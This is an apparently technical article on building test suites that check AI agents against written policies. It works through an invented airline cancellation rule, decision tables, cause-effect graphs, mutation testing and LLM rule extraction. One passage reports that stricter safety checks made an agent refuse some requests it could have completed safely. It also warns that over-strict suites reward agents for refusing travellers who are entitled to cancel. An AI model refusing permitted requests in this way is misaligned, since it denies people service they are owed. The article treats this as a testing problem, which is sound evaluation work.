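# Generating Test Suites from Natural-Language Policies with Software Testing Methods

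## What it means to test a system against a written policy

Many organisations give their AI systems a written policy with rules on what the system must, may or must not do, and when. An airline's customer-service agent has rules on refunds and cancellations, and a general chatbot has a usage policy that lists what it must not help with. Access-control systems, which decide who may open which file or record, are often based on sentences that a manager or lawyer wrote. Testing a system against such a policy means sending it requests for which the policy determines the right answer and checking whether the system gives that answer.

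*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the airline rules of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer conversations. Under one rule, a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight; otherwise, an economy ticket can be cancelled only if the customer has travel insurance. The usual way to make an agent follow such rules is to put the whole policy in its prompt, which doesn't guarantee compliance. Zwerdling and colleagues call this strategy "best-effort".

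Evaluation sets are usually reported with the number of cases and the number the system passed, but neither shows which rules the cases covered. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety benchmarks for language models can reveal that a model failed, but not which clauses of the policy have been tested. The gap may be wider still in open-source agent projects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence that only 7–8% of tests in these projects target non-functional requirements, among which it counts policy compliance, security and performance.

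### The cancellation policy

A small invented policy makes the problem easy to count:

> A booking can be cancelled if it was made in the last 24 hours, if it is in business class, or if the traveller has insurance and is cancelling because of illness or bad weather, unless any part of the trip has been flown.

It depends on five conditions, each of them true or false for a given request:

- **F** (flown): the traveller has already flown some part of the trip.
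- **H** (24 hours): the traveller made the booking in the last 24 hours.
- **B** (business): the booking is in business class.
- **I** (insured): the traveller has insurance.
- **R** (covered reason): the reason for cancelling is illness or bad weather.

On the natural reading, the agent should cancel exactly when

**not F, and (H or B or (I and R))**

F is an exception, a condition that withdraws what the rule would otherwise grant. A situation is one assignment of true or false to each of the five conditions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 situations.

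| Situations | How many | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| F true, the rest anything | 16 | refuse |
| F false, at least one of H and B true | 12 | cancel |
| F, H and B false, I and R both true | 1 | cancel |
| F, H and B false, I and R not both true | 3 | refuse |

Suppose a bad agent checks only whether the traveller has flown any part of the trip, refusing if they have and cancelling if they haven't. It ignores four of the five conditions but still gives the right answer in 29 of the 32 situations, or 91%. Another agent applies the whole policy correctly except that it never checks why an insured traveller wants to cancel. It is wrong in only one situation, where the traveller has flown no part of the trip, has an older booking that isn't business class, and is insured but has no covered reason. That situation is an ordinary one, because people buy insurance and then change their minds,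 but the agent would still get a perfect score on a suite of ten thousand test cases that left it out.

### Test cases, oracles, coverage and adequacy

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines a test case as an input on which the program runs during testing. For a policy, a more useful definition is a concrete request, any records behind it, and the expected result. For example, a traveller writes that she has the flu and wants to cancel. The booking record shows an insured economy ticket, bought three weeks ago, with no leg flown. The expected result is that the agent cancels the booking.

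Such a case is valid if it creates the intended situation and its expected result follows from the policy. Suppose the booking record in the flu case says "business" by mistake. The expected result is still "cancel" and a good agent still passes, but the case no longer tests the insurance rule. Such mistakes can also reverse the correct result. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes test requests that an access policy should refuse. Sometimes the model gave a file's owner and the requester the same identity, so the request met every condition for access. The system therefore checks each request meant to be refused and, if necessary, uses a fixed procedure to make one condition fail.

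The oracle is whatever decides whether the system's response was correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and notes that a person has to judge when no automatic oracle is good enough. For the cancellation policy, a program can check part of the outcome by looking in the database to see if the booking still stands. It can't tell whether the agent promised a cancellation and never made it, so a person or a judge model (a language model acting as the oracle) has to read the reply. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed research on oracles that language models write or act as, and found that just over half of the studies reach a verdict without a specification. A judge model used that way on airline cancellations would grade replies against its own idea of what a reasonable airline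 does, instead of the written policy.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of items that the suite exercises, so its usefulness depends on what is on the list. Lu and colleagues use policy clause coverage, which is the percentage of rules for which they produced at least one request violating the rule. This is better than counting test cases, but it is a fairly weak requirement. Four test cases are enough to touch every clause of the cancellation policy: a booking made this morning, a business-class booking, an insured traveller with the flu, and the same traveller after the first leg of the trip. The agent that never checks the reason for an insured cancellation still passes all four.

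Zhu and colleagues credit Goodenough and Gerhart, writing in 1975, with recognising that the central question in software testing is how much testing is enough. An adequacy criterion is a rule that answers this question. Formally, it is a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. Its value is either true or false, in which case the tester stops when it becomes true, or a number from 0 to 1 that measures how thorough the test set is. Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion strong enough to guarantee that any program that passed an adequate test set was free of errors. Howden showed within about a year that no computable criterion can meet this requirement, and researchers settled for approximations. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between meeting a criterion and being correct "remains unclear".

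With five conditions, a tester could run all 32 situations, and probably should. Ten more conditions raise the number to 32,768, and real policies are pages long. Each situation can also be worded in many ways. Testers therefore need a way to choose which cases to run, and software engineers have developed several.

### Three methods and where they came from

In specification-based testing, the tester derives tests from a description of what the system should do, without looking at its code. The tester splits the possible inputs into classes that the specification treats differently and takes at least one test from each. In *A Framework for Specification-Based Testing*, Stocks and Carrington (1996) formalized this approach with test templates and demonstrated it on specifications in Z, a mathematical notation for describing software. MacColl, Carrington and Stocks show in a case study, *An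 Experiment in Specification-based Testing*, that the framework lets the tester derive the oracle from the same specification as the test cases. Zhu and colleagues' definition of specification-based testing doesn't require a formal notation, so the specification can be prose. Lu and colleagues build directly on Stocks and Carrington. They took 16 policies from nine AI companies, had a language model turn each prohibition into a logical formula, and generated test requests that they could each trace back to a policy clause.

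Combinatorial interaction testing is for requests that vary in many ways at once. The tester lists the factors and their possible values, then builds a small table of tests in which every pair of values (or every triple, for a stricter test) occurs at least once. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the experimental designs that R. A. Fisher and others developed in the 1920s to improve agricultural production. *Orthogonal Latin Squares* (Mandl, 1985) illustrates the method with a field trial of four crops, four treatments and four ways of applying them. Testing every combination would take 64 plots, but a Latin square, in which each treatment appears once in every row and column, takes 16. Mandl then tested an Ada compiler the same way, using 16 tests instead of 256 for four factors with four values each.

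Fisher's designs are balanced, so each pair occurs equally often, but a software tester only needs each pair to occur at least once. Dropping the balance gives the covering array, which *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) treats as a generalisation of the older designs. Mandl's view that the small table yields about as much useful information as the exhaustive one holds only when a fault depends on few factors. The agent that never checks the reason is a counterexample, because it fails only when all five conditions take particular values together. Covering arrays are therefore better suited to varying the circumstances of a request than to testing the logic of the rule.

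Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. The tester makes copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on all of them. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, give the example of changing an "and" to an "or". Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the suite kills it if at least one test gives a different result than it does on the original program. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that it is possible to kill. Jia and Harman date the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, but *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) is usually credited. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests good enough to uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect, and it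 is the reason testers use such small faults.

Two years later Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the actions that follow. A policy is similar to a decision table, but the proof assumes that no two rules lead to the same actions, and Budd and colleagues give a counterexample for tables where some do. The cancellation policy breaks this assumption because three separate grounds all lead to "cancel". For policies of this kind, the coupling effect is reasonable to expect but not proven.

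The obvious alternative is to give a language model the policy and ask it for test cases. In such a model-written set, no separate rule governs which cases the model chooses. Zwerdling and colleagues did something close to this when they had a model write examples of compliance and violation for each rule, then turned the examples into tests. This approach is quick and the cases read naturally, but it doesn't obviously solve the hard part. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) presents a tool that turns prose access policies into executable rules and can generate tests with either a language model or fixed rules. The model did better on some complex policies, but both methods had trouble with nested or compound conditions and with rules about time, all of which appear even in the short cancellation policy.

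### What is different about a policy in prose

All three methods grew up around ordinary programs, with exact specifications, structured inputs and repeatable outputs. None of that holds here.

The first problem is that the specification is ambiguous. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking a model's reasoning while it runs, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of rules that are hard to check. Even a sentence without vague words can have two readings. In the cancellation policy, "unless" might apply to all three grounds or only to the last. The problem remains when a model does the translation. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system that converts policy prose into machine-readable rules, lists ambiguous and context-dependent language among the causes of incomplete or wrong rules.

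The input is free text. A test of an ordinary program can set R to true, but a test of an airline agent needs a traveller who mentions somewhere in a message that her son has a fever. Her booking date, three weeks ago, belongs in the booking record instead, and the message and the record have to be consistent. The wording may matter as well. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2023) warned that subtle changes in a prompt could lead to very different outputs from the models of that time, so a single wording is a limited test of how an agent handles a situation.

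The system may also answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Zwerdling and colleagues ran 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ten times each, with the policy in the agent's prompt. The agent scored 45% when the measure required one successful attempt and 23% when it required ten out of ten. The models date from 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between them shows that passing a test once is weak evidence that the agent applies the rule.

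Older testing methods suit some parts of an LLM application better than others. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) divides an application into an outer shell of ordinary software, a middle layer that assembles prompts, and the language model at the core. Traditional testing applies directly to the shell, must be reinterpreted for the middle layer, and must be replaced at the core. Huo and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted standard of adequacy for testing agents. A policy lets testers partly work around this by defining adequacy in terms of its rules instead of the model's internals.

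In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Rewrite the policy as a rule model, with explicit conditions, exceptions and outcomes, and settle the ambiguous passages with whoever owns the policy.
2. Choose situations from the logic of the rules, so that each condition gets a chance to change the outcome on its own.
3. Combine those situations with the circumstances of a request, such as its language or the order in which the traveller gives the facts.
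4. Write the requests and the records behind them, and fix every expected result before the system sees any of it.
5. Plant faults in the rule model and add tests for the faults that the suite misses.
6. Run the suite on the real system, several times per test case.
7. Compare the suite with a model-written set for the same policy, and look for what each of them leaves out.

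## Turning policy text into conditions, exceptions and outcomes

The first step is to rewrite the policy as a rule model. Every expected result in the finished suite comes from this model, so misreading the policy here will make the suite fail good agents and pass bad ones, however careful the later steps are.

### Building the rule model

The tester first splits the text into clauses and tags each one as an obligation, a prohibition, a permission, an exception or a definition. The tag determines what counts as a failure. An agent breaks the policy if it skips an action that is required, but not if it skips one that is only permitted. "A booking can be cancelled" is a permission for the traveller but presumably an obligation for the agent, since an airline that lets business-class travellers cancel doesn't want its agent to turn some of them away.

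The next step is to extract the conditions, including any thresholds. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants in which a language model splits compound clauses until each rule has one condition and one remedy. One example policy requires closing every window that is open more than 20% when the air conditioning is switched on. The model turns this into an instruction to read the window positions, a comparison ("greater than"), a threshold (20), and an action for each window over the threshold. Writing out the comparison forces a decision about a window that is open exactly 20%. The cancellation policy's time condition also needs to be spelled out, because "in the last 24 hours" could run from the payment or from the confirmation email, and a request might arrive at exactly 24 hours.

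Splitting can go too far. The insurance ground requires both insurance and a covered reason. If a tool splits it into "insured travellers can cancel" and "travellers with a covered reason can cancel", the rule model wrongly grants a cancellation in two more situations, when the traveller has only insurance or only a covered reason.

Policies also refer to other documents. If the airline lists the illnesses it accepts in an insurance leaflet, the leaflet is part of the policy, and the tester has to copy that list into the rule model.

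For the cancellation policy, the result might look like this:

| Item | Words in the policy | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | "made in the last 24 hours" | obligation | if H, cancel |
| G2 | "in business class" | obligation | if B, cancel |
| G3 | "has insurance and is cancelling because of illness or bad weather" | obligation | if I and R, cancel |
| X1 | "unless any part of the trip has been flown" | exception | if F, refuse, even if G1, G2 or G3 applies |
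| D1 | none | default | if no ground applies, refuse |

Each item should link to its source sentence. When the airline edits a sentence, the links show which tests to redo, and when a developer disputes a failed test, both sides can check the original wording. The default, D1, has no source sentence because the tester added it, and the table should clearly mark it as an addition.

The rule model also has to record which rule takes precedence when two conflict. X1 overrides the three grounds because "unless" introduces it, but policies often contain conflicts that no such word resolves. If another page of the airline's policy prohibits cancelling group bookings, a group booking in business class falls under two rules with opposite outcomes. A logic solver can find this conflict, but it can't determine which rule the airline wants to take precedence.

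Finally, the tester marks which rules are testable by naming the evidence that would reveal a violation. For the cancellation policy, the agent's reply and the booking database are enough. A rule requiring the airline to train staff to supervise the agent may be clear, but the tester can't check it by sending requests to the agent.

### What "if" and "unless" leave open

The formula "not F, and (H or B or (I and R))" depends on two choices that the wording of the policy doesn't force.

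One is to read "if" as "only if". The policy lists three grounds for cancelling but doesn't cover what happens when none of them holds. Taken literally, it settles 26 of the 32 situations. In 13 of these a ground holds and the traveller hasn't flown, so the agent should cancel. In the other 13 a ground holds but the exception takes the grant back. That leaves 6 situations in which no ground holds, and nothing in the sentence rules out a cancellation there. (A very strict reader could add that "unless" only withdraws a permission and forbids nothing, which would leave 19 situations open. This seems perverse for an airline policy.)

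Readers disagree about whether "if" in a requirement means "only if". For *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 104 people who write, implement or check software requirements. Each read 12 conditional sentences and chose what happens when the condition isn't met. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% were that the sentence doesn't define this, and 46.9% were that the consequence doesn't happen. The remaining 2.1% were that it happens anyway, an option the researchers included to catch careless reading.

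Participants disagreed even when the subject was familiar. Four of the sentences described an automatic car door, which the researchers expected every participant to understand, and 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary. For abstract sentences about "event A" and "event B", 55% of answers treated it as not necessary. Experience made no detectable difference on this question. Most participants worked in Germany and few were native English speakers, so the percentages might be different elsewhere. Still, a nearly even split among professionals means that a tester can't assume the policy's author shares her reading. Some tools assume that the condition is necessary. The one presented in *CiRA* (Frattini, Fischbach and Bauer, 2023) turns conditional sentences into test cases and always expects the effect to be absent when its causes are.

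The other choice is to let "unless" limit all three grounds and not just the insurance ground, which comes right before it. On the narrower reading, the agent should cancel exactly when

**H or B or (I and R and not F)**

The two readings give different answers in 12 of the 32 situations, namely those where the traveller has flown part of the trip and the booking is either recent or in business class. For example, a business-class traveller who has flown out may want to cancel the return leg, a request airlines probably get every day.

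| | "Unless" limits all three grounds | "Unless" limits only the insurance ground |
|---|---|---|
| A ground holds, so cancel | 13 | 25 |
| The exception takes the grant back, so refuse | 13 | 1 |
| No ground holds: refuse if "if" means "only if", otherwise open | 6 | 6 |

Testing only the situations where all of these readings agree works badly. There are just 14, and the answer is "cancel" in 13 of them, so an agent that cancels every booking on request would fail only one.

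Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) name both problems in *DRIP-R*. Coordination ambiguity includes cases where a modifier can attach to one item in a list or to several, like "unless" here. A missing condition is an "if" without a clear "otherwise". To find such passages in Amazon's returns policy, they had a language model propose ambiguities and two experts check them. They then built 400 customer scenarios that each depended on at least one of these ambiguities. Four models played the customer-service agent, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios.

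That figure overstates how much the models differ in their reading of the policy, because there were seven possible outcomes, including partial refunds and escalation to a person, and the same model didn't always choose the same one. When the researchers ran each model three times on a subset, a pair of runs matched between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. But people who saw only the task and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, so the ambiguity doesn't come from the models alone.

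Lawyers have conventions for such cases. Under the rule of the last antecedent, American courts normally apply a qualifier only to the phrase just before it, so "unless" would limit the insurance ground alone. Another convention treats a comma before the qualifier as a sign that it covers the whole list, and the cancellation policy has a comma there. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports "initial promise" from prompts that tell a model which interpretive strategy to follow. Such prompts can make a model's readings more consistent, but they are less useful for finding out what the airline meant, since whoever wrote its policy may never have heard of either convention.

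### Extraction by a language model

One person can build the rule model for a single sentence in an afternoon. For a long document, the obvious shortcut is to have a language model do it. *Executable Governance for AI* describes a system for this called Policy-to-Tests, which works in six steps:

1. It splits the document into passages. The developers tried single sentences, overlapping windows and whole paragraphs. Paragraphs worked best, because single sentences lost the qualifiers around them and overlapping windows led the model to restate the same rule.
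2. It can then filter for passages likely to contain a rule, using fixed cues such as words of obligation, exceptions, deadlines and cross-references. This saves money but can miss an obligation that has no explicit cue or runs over several bullet points.
3. A language model writes each rule in a fixed format. A judge model looks for missing or conflicting fields, and another model call makes small repairs. Optional checks include a logic solver that looks for rules requiring and forbidding the same thing, and slight paraphrases of the source that reveal fragile extractions.
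4. It merges duplicate rules.
5. A model marks each rule as testable or not and names the kind of evidence that would settle it, such as the system's outputs, its logs or its configuration.
6. If inputs and outputs are enough to check a rule, a model writes example prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

The rule format has separate fields for conditions and exceptions, along with fields for the requirement, whom it applies to, the hazard, the severity, the evidence and the source passage. Separating conditions from exceptions helps with testing because they have opposite effects on the outcome. But the format printed in the paper's appendix has no condition or exception field and doesn't allow extra fields, so the published scores presumably come from a fuller version.

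The developers ran the system on articles of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the HIPAA Privacy Rule (which protects medical records in the US) and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI:

| Document | Rules after merging | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs | Human-annotated passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules | 55% |
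| NIST AI risk framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules | 71% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules | 76% |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules | 75% |

The testable shares count any rule that has an objective check, even if that check is an inspection of the company's code or configuration. But a suite of requests can only test rules that can be observed in the system's behavior. That is 31 of 77 rules for HIPAA if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and none for the EU AI Act articles. An agent with a database is somewhat easier to test because the tester can also check what it changed.

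Two people independently annotated each passage to judge the extracted rules, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators scored 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, 0.76 on whether the rule was testable, but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to. These scores measure how much the annotators agreed, not how well the system performed.

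The system was much worse at capturing the content of the rules than at finding them. The average similarity between its fields and the human ones was 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages that the system missed seem to count as zero, but even without them the average would be only about 0.34 to 0.44. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes the rules as closely matching human baselines.

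A separate comparison of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini reports the similarity for each field. Conditions scored between 0.28 and 0.44, and exceptions between 0.79 and 0.93. At face value, the system handles exceptions far better than conditions, which would be surprising because the developers list nested exceptions among its failures.

More likely, the exceptions score is high because most rules have no exception. When the annotators and the model both left the exception field empty, that probably counted as a perfect match. In a document where 90% of rules have no exception, a system that never extracted one would then score about 0.9. The results fit this explanation. In all six configurations, the exceptions score is 0.01 to 0.03 below the share of passages that the system found, so nearly every passage it found must have scored close to full marks. The paper doesn't report how many rules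 had exceptions, so this is an inference. Until someone scores only the rules that have exceptions, the high score is weak evidence that the system can find them.

The low conditions score is the bigger problem for testing. Suppose the extraction drops the requirement for a covered reason from the cancellation policy. Under the resulting rule model, the agent should cancel for any insured traveller who hasn't flown, so the agent that never checks the reason passes every test. It passes even if the suite includes an insured traveller who hasn't flown and has no covered reason, because the expected result for that test is also to cancel.

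The judge and repair steps didn't fix this. With GPT-5-mini, they raised the score for identifying whom a rule applies to from 0.54 to 0.66, but the score for conditions fell from 0.44 to 0.43. Merging duplicates then reduced the share of passages found from 94% to 89%. Two rules that differ in a single condition can look like paraphrases, so a tester should probably link similar rules instead of deleting one. Both models are small and more than a year old, and current models probably do better.

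The output of such a system could reasonably serve as a first draft. The system processed the four documents for about $20, while the developers estimate that experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours for the same set, at five to eight minutes per rule. The developers also turned three of the HIPAA rules into filters on an assistant's output. On 60 prompts, the share of responses that a judge model marked as violations fell from 34% to 5%. These three rules were therefore useful, but they were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the rest.

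Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had models extract security rules from the design documents of two company applications and compared the results with rules written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for a human-resources application and 19.4% for a security application. That model is old by now, but a reviewer who reads only the extracted rules still can't see what is missing. The source links therefore have to work in both directions, so that every sentence of the policy links either to a rule or to a note explaining why there isn't one.

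### Reviewing the rule model

Few policy owners can read a logical formula, but most can tell whether a particular case looks right. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, relies on this ability in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates a chatbot's answers into formal logic and compares them with a company's rules. According to AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the service generates scenarios that are logically possible under the rules and shows the reviewer those most likely to be wrong first. If the reviewer gives a scenario a thumbs up, the service saves it as a test. If the reviewer gives it a thumbs down and explains what is wrong, the service proposes changes to the rules, which the reviewer can accept.

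AWS's example is a policy that gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for at least 12 months. The service might generate a scenario in which a full-time employee who has worked for three months is eligible. The reviewer rejects it, which reveals a missing or incorrect rule. This may well be the "if" problem again, because a rule that grants leave after 12 months doesn't exclude granting it after three unless someone adds "only". For the cancellation policy, the equivalent is a scenario in which the agent can cancel an insured traveller's booking just because she changed her mind.

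However, reviewing scenarios can miss omissions from the rule model, because the scenarios use only the conditions in that model. If the extraction missed the exception for flown trips, no scenario will mention whether the trip has been flown, and the reviewer will approve one in which the agent can cancel a business-class booking. Source links catch this kind of mistake better.

AWS recommends reviewing scenarios first and then adding question-and-answer tests, which check the translation from ordinary language. For example, "2 years" has to become 24 in a field that counts months. Several language models translate each answer, and if too few of the translations match, the service returns "translation ambiguous" along with the competing interpretations. This is an easy way to find unclear wording, but it misses passages that all the models mistranslate in the same way.

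*interwhen* is stricter about the link between rules and code. A language model writes a formal specification of each rule in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. One such rule is that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The model then writes a program that tests whether an agent's action obeys the rule, and a proof that the program always agrees with the specification. If the proof fails, the system rejects the program and the model tries again.

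A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy, which takes much less time than checking the code. The researchers did this for all 20 rules of a telecom policy and found no mismatches. They also used the programs to correct an agent while it worked. With the Lean programs and other checks, the agent scored 83.77% on the telecom tasks, compared with 87.70% when people had validated the programs by hand and 32.17% with no checks. These scores measure how much the checks help an agent, so they are only indirect evidence that the translation is right.

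The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy text. If the model attached "unless" to the insurance ground alone, the proof would still succeed, and the program would enforce the wrong policy without reporting an error. Lean also takes effort to write, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls such languages cumbersome because they need so much detail at each step. For five conditions, a table of 32 rows serves the same purpose, and the policy's owner can read it.

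Sometimes the rule model matches the written policy, but the policy itself is wrong. *interwhen* ran its agent on ten practice tasks and examined the failures. For example, the written policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. Adding rules found in this way raised the agent's score from 42.11% to 71.10%. A tester can look for similar errors by comparing the rule model with a few past decisions that the airline considers correct. The policy's owner needs to review each difference, since the past decision might be the mistake.

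### Vague terms and questions for the policy's owner

Some terms have no exact boundary, such as "bad weather", or "reasonable" in a rule that might require the agent to offer a "reasonable" alternative flight. Borkakoty and colleagues cite Amazon's requirement that returned items be "unused", which leaves unclear whether a customer may try something on.

The tester should first look for a definition elsewhere in the policy. If there isn't one, the owner may be willing to supply a threshold, for instance that weather is bad when the national weather service has issued a warning for either airport. The tester shouldn't invent the threshold herself, because the suite would then fail agents for breaking a rule the airline never made.

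If the owner wants to keep the vague word, the tester can still use cases that clearly fit it and cases that clearly don't. For "bad weather", these could be a hurricane that closes the airport and a light drizzle. For a "reasonable" alternative flight, they could be one on the same afternoon and one three weeks later. The tester can also include borderline cases, either without an expected outcome, for a person to read, or with a weaker requirement, such as that the agent explain its decision or pass the request to a colleague.

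Interpreting vague rules strictly can make an agent safer but less helpful. *interwhen* generated checks from a loosely worded safety policy that included a warning against using tools before obtaining the necessary information. The agent's safety score rose from 48.75% to 58.34%, but its helpfulness on tasks that it could have completed safely fell from 98.24% to 95.38%. Adding checks derived from each request raised safety to 72.31% and lowered helpfulness to 89.26%. A test suite that interprets rules too strictly would reward an airline agent for refusing travellers who are entitled to cancel.

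When policy text is ambiguous, the tester can write out the possible readings and list the situations in which they give different outcomes. If no real request could fall into any of those situations, the tester can drop the question. Otherwise, the tester should send the text back to its writers unless someone with authority has already chosen a reading.

An experiment by Borkakoty and colleagues supports changing the policy itself at that point. They ran 80 of their scenarios with the original policy, with a clarified policy, and with a fixed rule in the agent's prompt for resolving the case. The clarified policy improved 14 of the 16 scores (four models on four measures). On average, the fixed rule did worse than the clarified policy on every measure, because it sometimes forced outcomes that contradicted the model's own reasoning. A judge model gave the scores, so the size of the improvement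 is uncertain.

A language model can help with the rewriting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes a process that repeatedly revises rules to make them less ambiguous, and reports early signs that this makes interpretation more consistent. The owner still has to approve the result, because models can consistently interpret a rule in a way she never intended.

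The best way to ask is with concrete requests. Fischbach and colleagues recommend showing people the positive and negative test cases generated from a sentence and asking if the negative case is valid too. For the cancellation policy, two questions are enough:

- A traveller with an insured economy ticket, bought three weeks ago, has changed her mind about the trip. She hasn't flown any of it. Should the agent cancel?
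- A business-class traveller has flown out and wants to cancel the return leg. Should the agent cancel?

If the owner answers no to both, the natural reading was right, and the airline can replace its sentence with one that doesn't need interpreting:

> The agent must cancel a booking on request if the traveller has flown no part of the trip and at least one of these is true: the traveller made the booking in the last 24 hours; the booking is in business class; the traveller has insurance and is cancelling because of illness or bad weather. In all other cases the agent must refuse.

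The default now has a source sentence, and all 32 situations have an expected result. If the owner can't decide yet, the tester can still run the disputed situations and report what the agent did, but shouldn't count them as passes or failures.

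## Choosing tests from the logic of the rules

Once every situation has an expected result, the tester can choose which situations to turn into tests. Stricter criteria for this choice rule out more faulty agents but usually require more tests.

Each situation can be written as five digits, in the order F, H, B, I, R, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, 00011 describes an insured traveller with the flu who has flown no part of the trip and has an economy ticket bought weeks ago.

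### One test per clause

The weakest criterion requires one test per clause, and passing shows only that the agent got each clause right once. The agent that checks only whether the traveller has flown passes all four tests for the cancellation policy, and so does the one that never checks the reason for an insured cancellation. If the default counts as a clause, there is a fifth test, in which the traveller has no ground for cancellation (00000). The first agent fails this test, but the second still passes.

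Even this guarantee depends on what counts as testing a clause. *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from an aircraft's flight guidance system, where certain cues must appear on the display when the autopilot engages. A test that leaves the autopilot off meets this requirement, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Similarly, a three-week-old booking makes H false, so it satisfies the rule "if H, cancel" whatever the agent does. The paper therefore defines a stricter criterion, antecedent coverage, which requires the "if" part of each requirement to be true in at least one test.

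### One test per row of a decision table

In this decision table for the cancellation policy, a dash means that the condition makes no difference in that row.

| Row | F | H | B | I | R | Outcome | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | – | – | – | refuse | 16 |
| 2 | no | yes | – | – | – | cancel | 8 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | – | – | cancel | 4 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | cancel | 1 |
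| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | refuse | 1 |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | – | refuse | 2 |

The last column adds up to 32 and no two rows overlap, so the table covers every situation exactly once. This is a useful check on the rule model. To complete the table, the tester also has to write down the cases where no ground applies (rows 5 and 6), which are easy to forget when working from the text.

Writing one test per row requires six tests, and an agent that passes them all gets each row right in at least one situation. The weakness is that the tester can fill in the dashes any way she likes. If she always fills them with "no", the tests are 10000, 01000, 00100, 00011, 00010 and 00000. An agent that never checks whether the traveller has flown passes, because the only traveller who has flown has no ground for cancelling anyway. An agent that never checks for insurance also passes, because no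 test has an uninsured traveller with a covered reason.

### Cause-effect graphs

In a cause-effect graph, each condition is a node linked to the outcome through "and", "or" and "not". The tester works backwards from the outcome. To test an "or", she makes one cause true at a time, because a second true cause could hide a fault in the first. To test an "and", she makes all the causes true once, then makes each one false in turn.

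Frattini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that shuts down when someone pushes a red button or the power fails. The graph gives three tests: only the button, only the power failure, and neither. It leaves out the combination in which both happen. In a longer example, the power failure counts only if there is no backup power, which is the same structure as "business class, or insured with a covered reason". For this example, their tool, CiRA, produces five tests out of eight possible combinations. Each cause then has to produce the effect without help from another cause, which removes the worst choices that the dashes in a decision table allow.

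CiRA is also the subject of the clearest study of this method on ordinary prose, by Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements*. The tool works in three steps:

1. A classifier decides whether a sentence contains a conditional. The researchers trained it on 8,430 requirement sentences, half of them with conditionals.
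2. A second model labels the words of the sentence as causes, effects, "and", "or", negations or irrelevant text. It also splits each cause and effect into a variable ("the red button") and a condition ("is pushed").
3. Fixed rules turn the labels into a cause-effect graph and derive the tests from it. "And" binds more tightly than "or", and where a list has a comma instead of a connective, the tool uses the next connective in the sentence.

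CiRA produces positive tests, in which the effect should occur. If the user chooses to read "if" as "only if", it also produces negative tests, in which the effect should not occur.

The researchers compared the tool's tests with those that people had already written at three companies:

| | Allianz (insurance) | Ericsson (telecoms) | Kostal (automotive) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a conditional | 127 of 219 | 49 of 109 | 79 of 135 | 255 of 463 |
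| Existing manual tests for them | 309 | 65 | 204 | 578 |
| Share that CiRA reproduced | 76.1% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| Additional tests from CiRA | 58 | 47 | 31 | 136 |
| Additional tests that were relevant | 47 | 10 | 23 | 80 |

The researchers asked test designers at each company which additional tests were relevant. These designers knew the system but hadn't written the original tests. Only five designers took part, including one at Ericsson.

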